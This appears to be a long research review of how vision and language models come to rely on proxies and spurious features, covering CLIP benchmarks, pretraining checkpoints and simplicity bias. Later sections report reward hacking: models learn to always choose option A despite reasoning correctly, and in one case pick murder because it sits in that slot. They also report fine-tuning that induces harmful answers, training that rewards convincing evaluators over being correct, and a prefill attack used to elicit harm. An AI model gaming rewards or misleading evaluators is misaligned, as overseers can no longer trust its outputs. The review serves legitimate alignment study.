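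Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point gain on UrbanCars to curation, the selection of better image-text pairs. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 per cent, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1 per cent. But DFNDR-2B also includes "dataset reinforcement", which adds information produced by other models, such as synthetic captions. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averaged only 62.8 per cent.

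A more direct comparison is between CommonPool, with a billion examples, and DataComp-1B, its filtered counterpart. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0 per cent on UrbanCars, but on CelebA models trained on DataComp-1B scored 81.1 per cent and those trained on CommonPool scored 52.7 per cent. Filtering might therefore help with some spurious features and not others, though differences between the models could also explain part of this.

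### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size and data. They built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs of 45 kinds of animal, dividing each animal's photographs into an easy group with one background and a hard group with another. The CLIP model they used to build the test recognized 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

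Among models trained on the two-billion-pair version of LAION, the difference in accuracy between the easy and hard groups shrank as the models grew, from 20.0 points for the smallest model in the main comparison to 10.6 for the largest. More data from a similar source helped much less. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million pairs to 2 billion reduced the difference from 20.9 to 20.0 points in one model design and from 17.6 to 16.0 in a larger one. With the filtered DataComp-1B data, the differences were 16.1 and 9.4 points.

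The two surveys disagree even about the same released models. On UrbanCars, the LAION-trained ViT-H/14 scored 24 points below the smaller ViT-L/14 in worst-group accuracy. On CounterAnimal, its accuracy drop was 3.4 points smaller than ViT-L/14's. So the disagreement must come at least partly from the tests and measures, not just the choice of models.

Wang and colleagues also studied why CLIP learns backgrounds. They proved that a simplified version of CLIP will match captions to backgrounds if the background is a strong enough feature and almost always corresponds to the object. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures where colour usually indicated the category. CLIP's training method gave no more protection against relying on colour than ordinary supervised training did. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness does not come from its loss function.

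One weakness is that Wang and colleagues used a small CLIP model to choose the photographs. They kept an animal only if this model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, then put the background with the highest accuracy in the easy group and the one with the lowest in the hard group. Their analysis of scale excluded models that shared the small model's design or training dataset. Even so, a large model may do better on the test partly because its mistakes differ from the small model's.

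### Background or difficulty?

CounterAnimal's hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out each animal and putting it on a plain grey background. The difference between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds were the only cause. When they used another method that marks the animal for the model but leaves the background visible, the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

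In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked for the part of each image that led to a model's answer. They divided the image into regions, blocked the model's access to each in turn, and measured how much the match with the chosen category weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential regions lay mostly outside the animal.

The CLIP model examined misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Only 6.23 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26 per cent of those on hard ones were background-driven. By this measure, backgrounds account for about 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

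In the grey-background test, backgrounds account for much more of the difference, about 6.5 of 15 points. The method of Agarwal and colleagues may underestimate the influence of backgrounds, since a background could change a close decision between a jaguar and a cheetah even if the model relied mainly on the animal. Both studies still suggest that a good part of what CounterAnimal measures is how hard the animals are to recognize. Larger models are better at recognizing difficult animals, so they could score higher without relying any less on backgrounds.

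Agarwal and colleagues' own test supports this interpretation. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories on 20 kinds of background, then tested 18 image-text models on the results. For three LAION-trained models of increasing size, accuracy was 59.7, 60.2 and 61.6 per cent, and the background-driven share of errors was 16.9, 16.4 and 17.8 per cent. The larger models therefore made slightly fewer errors overall but about as many because of backgrounds. When the objects were smaller in the picture, however, the share fell with model size, from 35.5 to 32.7 per cent.

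### Looking inside the models

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found spurious features by examining CLIP's internal workings, without deciding in advance which features to test. They split embeddings into thousands of components, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of image. They then looked for components that contributed unusually strongly when a model confidently assigned a picture to the wrong category. They found more than 220 problems, some due to spurious features and others to ambiguous words, such as "crane", or to writing in the picture.

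They measured how well models of several sizes ranked genuine examples of a category above these misleading images. Larger models consistently did better, although none was free of the problems. Larger models were also better at separating genuine examples from unrelated pictures. As with CounterAnimal, the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition in general rather than a stronger preference for the intended feature.

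The same study shows how further training can introduce a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP, and the classifier learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a skin lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the test images reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent. Classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings were also more vulnerable to spurious features in ordinary photographs than CLIP's zero-shot method was.

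### Why surveys are weak evidence about cause

A survey of more than 650 released models by Feuer and colleagues shows how such comparisons can mislead. Of the 100 most robust models, 60 were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and 40 were convolutional networks, an older type that scans an image for local patterns. But when the researchers trained one of each type on the same data, the convolutional network was more robust at every dataset size they tried. They attribute the survey result to newer transformer variants and, at the largest scales, to more training data.

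Model size has the same problem. In that survey, 54 of the 86 models with over 100 million parameters were among the 100 most robust, compared with 13 of the 438 with fewer than 50 million. Extra parameters may have caused only some of the larger models' advantage.

Sarridis and colleagues compared models with the same design and dataset, which removes some of these differences. Training length and other settings that developers adjust for each size can still vary, and most sizes in a group have only one training run. Swings of 20 to 50 points between neighbouring sizes could reflect those settings or chance. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the whole training process.

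Surveys are more useful for disproving general claims. Sarridis and colleagues found many matched pairs in which the larger model did much worse and others in which it did better, so larger models are neither always less reliant on spurious features nor always more so.

None of these surveys measured the distinguishing share, the fraction of the models' training data that shows objects against unusual backgrounds. Nobody counted how many web photographs show a pickup truck in a city street or a polar bear on grass, so it is unknown how much evidence the models had against relying on backgrounds to identify objects.

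## Language models: whether internet-scale text separates goals from proxies

Large language models learn from trillions of words of web pages, books and forum posts. Nobody has counted how often this text describes cases where a proxy is achieved but the intended goal is not, or the reverse, but for familiar goals the number must be large. Many novels have flatterers who win approval without helping anyone, and customers complain online about support staff who closed a ticket without fixing the fault. A language model's training text includes thousands of such cases before its developers choose any fine-tuning examples, whereas a maze agent saw cheese away from the corner only if an experimenter put it there.

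### The case that text breaks the tie

The argument that two goals will fit the data equally well, however much data is added, assumes that α, the share of the data that distinguishes them, is zero or tiny. That assumption looks false for internet text when the goals are "help people" and "win their approval". The image-text models give this view some support, because how well they handled unusual test images depended on where their training images came from.

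In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how such text could affect a model's later behaviour. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Suppose that in text resembling the company's help-desk chats, sincere helpers are 20 times as common as people who only want the customer to go away. If both would have written the same replies, the chats don't change the 20 to 1 odds in favour of the sincere helper. The fine-tuning data still fit both goals equally well, but pretraining has supplied a strong inductive bias towards the intended one.

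The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is more optimistic still. It argues that models absorb values from human writing and that feedback then refines those values. It also argues that norms constrain today's models from the start, because the models generate their behaviour from human writing. The essay contrasts them with the machine in older thought experiments, which understood human values perfectly but was indifferent to them.

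Both accounts depend on later training drawing out the intended character. *The persona selection model* also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether something outside that character could have aims of its own. The essay *Alignment by default* divides the optimistic case into two questions: whether a powerful enough model learns human values from unlabelled data, and whether later training uses what it learned. Its author estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that current methods lead to aligned AI by default.

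### Having a concept and acting on it

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word. To predict how a story about a support call continues, it helps to know whether the customer is satisfied or has given up, because satisfied customers write thank-you notes and those who have given up write bad reviews. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to tell the two apart, but it doesn't reward the model for preferring either outcome. It rewards the model as much for predicting a lazy technician's words as for predicting a conscientious one's.

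Now suppose the software company fine-tunes this model on its original chats, where fixes and silence always occur together. The model can recognize each of them because the pretraining text had plenty of examples that distinguish them, but pretraining didn't reward helping customers. Fine-tuning does, but in these chats pursuing either one earns the same reward.

If asked whether a customer who gave up has been helped, the finished assistant will say no whichever goal it has learned, so a test of its knowledge would not reveal its goal. The same gap between knowledge and goals appeared in the small models that could detect grammatical features before they preferred them, and in the dispatcher that endorsed the charter while choosing the cheaper crew.

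So pretraining can teach both concepts without determining which one the reward will reinforce. It may still make one more likely than the other, as in the 20-to-1 example, but experiments are needed to find out which one and by how much.

### Early evidence from large models

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They put ten dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. The model's parameters did not change, so the ten dialogues served as the training set.

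Gopher did well when a new expression had one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied, even though the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher could do the sum, and the number 6 must have appeared many times in its training text, but the ten example dialogues in the prompt fitted "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well.

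InstructGPT may be a second case. OpenAI fine-tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that most fine-tuning questions were innocent, so being informative always counted as being helpful. But the people rating the answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault.

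The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, selected eleven such tasks. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried them on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still got worse on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

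One of the six tasks describes a bet with a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. Someone takes the bet and wins, and the model must judge whether taking it was the right decision. Accuracy was 47 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent at 8 billion, 45 per cent at 62 billion and 88 per cent at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that the smallest model can do neither the real task nor an easier distractor, which here is noticing that the bet paid off. In their account, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and the largest can ignore it. A help-desk network that can detect silence but not a working program is like the medium-sized models.

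The recovery was often incomplete. When asked to give a famous quotation a new ending, the largest model was right 40 per cent of the time and the smallest 55 per cent. In another task, the prompt told the model to treat "50+47" as text and name its first digit. Accuracy fell steadily from 72 per cent in the smallest model to 44 per cent in the largest, which had 540 times as many parameters. Adding one solved example of the intended rule to the prompt raised the largest model's score to 69 per cent.

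### Six tests during pretraining

If training on internet text gradually led models to follow the underlying task rather than the surface pattern, that tendency should strengthen as pretraining goes on. Wen and colleagues looked for this in OLMo 3, a family of open models released with their training data and many checkpoints (copies saved during training). They studied versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and repeated the prompting tests on Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion. All the checkpoints came from the general stage of pretraining, in which the text arrives in random order, so further training added more data from the same distribution.

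They wrote six kinds of test in which a surface pattern and the underlying task lead to different answers:

| What the prompt contains | Test question | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | Find a if 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
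| 32 sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Obviously true and obviously false claims, correctly labelled | Does a day on Mercury last longer than its year? | No | Yes |
| No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 100 ordinary facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | No particular answer | That person's doctor |

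The repeated answers, the running numbers and the obvious claims closely resemble ambiguous training. Every example in the prompt fits both rules, so the model's choice between them comes from the inductive bias it acquired in pretraining. The swapped labels are different because the examples contradict the familiar meaning of the words, and the model has to follow the examples instead.

On the running numbers, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The fall and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of its training text so far. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings across their tests. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger model recognized Adolf Hitler from unremarkable facts about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on questions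 that required using this identity jumped between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next.

Meanwhile, accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen no sign that the model's preference had reversed.

Several simple explanations for the swings fail. The swings also appear in the probabilities the model gives to each answer, so they are not just tiny changes that flip its choice between two nearly tied answers. One more training step hardly changed those probabilities, even with an unusually large step size. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them. The models had also trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as is considered efficient for their size, so undertraining does not explain the swings.

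Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of computing an answer compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. To test this, they continued training a checkpoint of the larger model on selected parts of the original data. When the text was chosen to favour either the running-number pattern or arithmetic, the model stuck with the favoured method. When the text was chosen at random, the model kept swinging between the two. The experiment was small and used only one test. It is also puzzling that stretches of tens of billions of shuffled tokens would differ enough to matter, since their overall composition must be almost identical.

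The result adds to the claim that same-distribution data cannot break a tie. Such data changed the model's preference repeatedly and by a large amount, but not steadily towards either rule. Wen and colleagues also could not predict the preference well from the complexity of the network's internal computation. Their best measures had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 with performance, while a random measure chosen in the same way reached 0.4.

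### Size reduces the swings

The smaller OLMo model often failed to move beyond the surface pattern. It scored near 0 per cent throughout pretraining on a letter-counting test with repeated answers, and it mostly gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The larger model followed the underlying task more often and behaved more consistently across datasets, but it could still lose this behaviour. Wen and colleagues conclude that large models go through the same reversals on harder tasks.

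Another comparison was between models trained with equal amounts of computation instead of equal amounts of text. A larger model uses more computation per token, so with the same computation it is trained on less text. Larger models did better when the amount of text was the same, but when computation was the same, smaller models trained on more text did about as well.

Other studies find that adding parameters can improve a model in one respect and worsen it in another. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how strongly models favour words merely because they appeared in the prompt. In two model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, larger models were better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words, and both trends followed smooth curves.

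*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) taught models new facts about a system of categories and tested whether they extended a property to related cases. Models with more pretraining generally did better, but larger models did worse when the amount of data was held fixed, possibly because they could memorize the facts individually and had less need of a general rule. If so, they resemble the large image classifiers, which memorized the birds on unusual backgrounds.

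### The same fine-tuning with opposite effects

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Wen and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning from many checkpoints of the same pretraining run and measured how the probability of choosing harmful answers changed. The fine-tuning made the model more harmful at some checkpoints and slightly safer at others, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on.

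This matters because the optimistic case depends on fine-tuning drawing out something that pretraining has put in place. If the link between "writes insecure code" and "means harm" is present at some checkpoints and absent at others, the link between a company's good examples and the goal it intends might vary in the same way.

Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this in ordinary fine-tuning. They picked one checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion. They trained both on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the first words of the answer themselves. The earlier checkpoint scored 53 per cent for robustness to this attack, compared with 21 per cent for the later one, and it also did better than the final checkpoint. Developers normally start from the final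 checkpoint, so they may be discarding a better starting point, although a comparison of so few checkpoints cannot show how often this happens.

### Correlations that the text preserves

Varied text does not help separate a goal from a proxy if the two coincide in almost everything people write. Claims that sound plausible are usually true, and implausible ones usually false, so a model trained on the web could do well by tracking plausibility instead of truth. In the test with the claim about Mercury, Wen and colleagues found that models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, with no steady improvement as pretraining progressed.

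The test included two kinds of exception, surprising truths and common misconceptions. Encyclopedias and textbooks state surprising truths correctly, so the web contains correctly labelled evidence that truth and plausibility differ. Many writers get the common misconceptions wrong, however. Their text is like distinguishing examples that the help-desk engineer has marked incorrectly, and more text from the same writers repeats the error. A model that predicts text well should learn to predict the misconception in a casual forum post and the correction in an encyclopedia. It would then have concepts of both truth and plausibility, and later training would still have to determine which one becomes its goal.

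Associations between words cause a similar problem. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, and found that the result depended heavily on whether the words were related. In an invented example, "the letter was delivered by the stamp" describes something impossible in related words, while "the letter was delivered by the astronomer" describes something odd but possible. People seldom write about either, so ordinary text does little to train a model to distinguish events that could happen from events described in related words.

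Help-desk records on the web may likewise fail to separate the silence proxy from the goal. When a support-forum thread ends after a suggested fix, a reader usually cannot tell whether the fix worked or the person gave up. People describe the difference in complaints elsewhere, but the threads most like the company's chats often don't show it.

When text does not separate a goal from a proxy, later training can push a model further toward the proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The report classes this as a flawed reward, but a model that already had a concept of "sounds right" would have needed to learn little more to behave this way.

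### When the right answer is always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, directly tested whether a pretrained model's knowledge keeps it from learning a proxy. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,266 of them for reinforcement learning. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A, while the other version shuffled the options for the same questions. Rewards for correct answers were accurate in both versions, but in the first α was zero, meaning that no question separated "solve the problem" from "choose A".

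They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on shuffled options, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right about 67 per cent of the time and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training on data where A was always correct, it was right 26 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. The same change in training data lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 82 to 31 per cent and raised its choice of A from 26 to 94 per cent.

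The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether they had forgotten how to do the mathematics. Often they had not. In one problem, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another. That was option D, and the model chose A, which said $3. The table gives the share of test questions on which another language model judged the reasoning to support the right answer although the chosen option was wrong:

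| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave lower figures, such as 19 per cent instead of 66 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. But there was still the same gap between working out the answer and choosing it. This is a very clear case of a model that has the intended concept but acts on another rule.

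The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone cannot be the reason. Part of the explanation may be that the two rules did not earn equal reward for most models. A model that can solve only 67 per cent of the problems earns an average correctness reward of 0.67 by trying to solve them, and 1 by choosing A. The proxy's advantage shrinks as the model gets better at mathematics. Mishra and colleagues also began training with a stage in which the models gave only a letter and no reasoning, which would have made solving the problems harder and the proxy more attractive. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about goals that a model can achieve equally well than its perfect correlation suggests.

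### Transfer to other questions

The tendency to choose A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology, management and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent after training on shuffled options. In one run of the 3-billion-parameter version, the share of A answers rose from 34 to 82 per cent.

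Mishra and colleagues then asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). The smaller of these two Qwen models chose killing in 4 per cent of 50 attempts before training and in 84 per cent after training with A always correct. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model had learned to choose A rather than to favour murder, but what it must have learned about murder from its pretraining text did not stop it from choosing A. Most of the larger models stayed near zero, and because there was only one such question, the result is best treated as an illustration.

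A further 200 training steps on shuffled options almost completely corrected some models. Others improved on mathematics but kept favouring option A in other subjects. Two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A for about 84 per cent of the general questions, and when killing was option A, the model still chose it 70 per cent of the time. In these models, examples that distinguished the goal from the proxy in one subject did not fully remove the proxy from the other subjects it had spread to.

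### Selecting among behaviours a model already has

If pretraining supplies many possible characters, reinforcement learning may mainly change which one appears. Under Barzdukas and colleagues' formula, the likelier of two equally rewarded policies becomes even more likely relative to the other. They also prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. They built language models to test whether real training behaves this way.

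In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered science questions marked A and refused the same questions marked B, and Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions marked A. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 to 0 on B. Training on B instead produced the opposite result. The drop to zero also occurred in models from other families and in one with 27 billion parameters.

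A larger version had six labels and twenty policies, and each policy answered questions for only three of the labels. Training on three labels selected the one policy that answered questions for all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. More training on the same three labels could only have strengthened that selection.

Adding new kinds of data helped only with the kinds added. In another experiment, each policy in the mixture had a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and it answered questions dated up to that year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 policy the most common, and further training on 2026 made the 2026 policy the most common. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because no policy answered them.

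Barzdukas and colleagues chose these policies so that generalization would fail, and they acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different. No policy in the first experiment answered questions with both labels. Such a policy would have earned the same reward as Alice on the questions marked A, and by their formula the outcome would have depended on which of the two was more common at the start. The optimistic case similarly requires pretraining to supply a policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere and starts out more likely than any rival that earns as much reward during fine-tuning.

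### Proxies that fine-tuning adds

Internet text cannot separate a goal from a proxy that exists only in the fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues found many such proxies in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all 940,000 of its fine-tuning examples. For example, the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, 85 per cent of them in a single set of programming exercises, and the finished model tended to write code when a request used formal language.

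About 250 other examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. It also began to deny true ones, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The rules "reject what is false" and "reject questions about who invented what" would have produced the same replies in the training examples. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with added examples of true inventions and correct answers, the false denials became less common, and the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims. Adding correctly scored examples of the missing kind had also helped in the maze games.

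Murray and colleagues compared models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on the same examples. They measured three other unintended habits, including giving very short answers to questions in Malay. The smallest model followed these habits most consistently, but all three models had clearly learned them.

Commercial models had similar faults. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. The model had the right sum available each time, but whether it contradicted the user depended on how the question was worded. It always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?"

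Anthropic uses more than general pretraining to shape the goals of its Claude models. It trains them on documents written to reflect its constitution, which states the values it intends them to have, and on demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions. It also uses reinforcement learning in varied environments. Anthropic tested the models in situations that were unlike their training and tempted them to misbehave, and found that each of these steps reduced misbehaviour.

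## Whether larger networks' preference for simple rules favours the intended goal

Anthropic tries to influence Claude's inductive bias directly by training it on documents about its constitution. Where developers make no such effort, a general preference for simple rules may decide between goals that fit the training data equally well. Several researchers think this preference grows stronger as networks get larger. Whether that would favour the intended goal depends on which goal is simpler for the particular network.

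### What "simple" means

One measure of simplicity, which needs no training, counts a function as simple if a network with randomly chosen parameters often computes it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this measure to a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The researchers estimate that the functions' probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude.

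Description length is another measure. A function of this kind amounts to a string of 128 digits, one for each combination of inputs, and a compression program can estimate how few bits the string needs. "Always answer no" needs very few. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the frequent functions had short descriptions, as a bound from information theory predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) is f's estimated description length. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on the function. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

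A rule can also be called simple if a network learns it quickly, from few examples or in few training steps. Marty and colleagues in effect measured this when they estimated how many bits each rule takes to state.

These measures often agree, but sometimes they differ. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish maze, marking the dish in six grids instead of one made agents more likely to pursue it, although the goal "go to the dish" then takes no fewer bits to state.

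### How strong the preference can be

Random networks are a guide to trained ones only if training preserves their bias towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this with a type of network in which a wider range of starting parameters weakens that bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit the training half perfectly, so which one a network learned depended almost entirely on its inductive bias.

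When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias towards simplicity made far fewer errors on the unseen half. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly. A preference for simplicity therefore helps if the target is simple. But the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. If the target is the intended goal, such a function is a proxy that fits every training example.

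Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how completely a network can settle on the simpler of two features. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary it needed to separate the two labels had fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, any one of 50 inputs was enough to separate the labels perfectly, but the first needed a boundary with only one piece, while each of the others needed several. The trained networks relied on the first input alone, and scrambling the other 49 had no effect on their answers.

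An experiment with images gave the same result. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it saw only the vehicles. In both experiments the distinguishing share was zero, so the data favoured neither feature.

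The networks sometimes relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the first input, which was the simple feature, correct only 95 per cent of the time and left the others perfect. The networks still relied on the first input and were right on about 95 per cent of new examples. They had fitted more than 98 per cent of the training examples, more than the first input alone allows, so they had probably memorized many of the exceptions, as the large classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues did. Averaging the predictions of several networks did not solve the problem, because each network relied on the same feature.

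### Whether size strengthens it

Huh and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that deep networks favour simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". They offer this as one possible reason why capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly, and better language models resembled image models more closely.

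This is indirect evidence at best. Huh and colleagues give two other explanations for the same convergence: training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, and larger networks come closer to the best one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some of the convergence is also an artefact of how similarity is measured. Common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match among them looks better by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which examples went together. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained.

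Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested the preference more directly in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, using number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i, where i is the position in the sequence counting from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

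Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared Chronos forecasting models of different sizes. They started with a straight line or a single wave and wrote two continuations, a simple one that carried on the pattern and a complex one that added more waves. Describing each added wave's frequency, height and timing takes a known number of bits, so the researchers could control how much more complex the second continuation was. The largest model favoured the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones.

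In both studies, though, favouring the simple sequence is hard to separate from recognizing the pattern. A model that cannot work out the pattern (2 + i) × i cannot favour it. At the widest gaps, Yu and colleagues also deliberately made the complex continuation depart sharply from what came before. The larger models may therefore have been better at predicting the sequences, without having a stronger preference for the simpler of two explanations they could recognize equally well.

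*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) examines a case closer to a tie between rules. Transformers were trained on two kinds of sequence, one in which the next symbol depends on the last symbol and one in which it depends on the last three. A rule that uses three symbols can reproduce one that uses a single symbol, so both rules fit a sequence of the simpler kind. The larger transformers also used the simpler rule and needed less training to start doing so, but this doesn't show that their preference for it was stronger in the end. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed much more capacity to use the simpler rule consistently.

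Studies of random parameters, however, suggest that making a network larger does little to strengthen its preference for simple rules. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network is large enough to compute almost any function, more parameters should hardly change how likely each function is. Mingard and colleagues found that their small trained networks behaved much like a theoretical network of infinite width, and they conclude that size is not an important factor in why networks generalize at all. They could weaken the bias towards simple functions but not significantly strengthen it. Adding layers to their adjustable networks pushed them towards more complex functions and raised their error on pictures of digits and objects. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues likewise saw almost no difference between six sizes of network in the experiment with the unreliable input.

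Pretraining may explain much of the disagreement. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2 favoured repetitive sequences even with random parameters, and that pretraining strengthened this preference. A larger model learns more from its pretraining text, and most patterns in that text are simple compared with random ones. So there is fair evidence that large pretrained models favour simple continuations more than small ones do, but little evidence that extra parameters alone cause this.

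### The training algorithm matters too

Most research on simplicity bias uses ordinary gradient descent or a close variant. Some developers have switched to Muon, a faster algorithm that rescales each update so that it changes a layer's weights equally in every direction it affects. DeepSeek-V4, for example, was trained with Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) found that, in simplified networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

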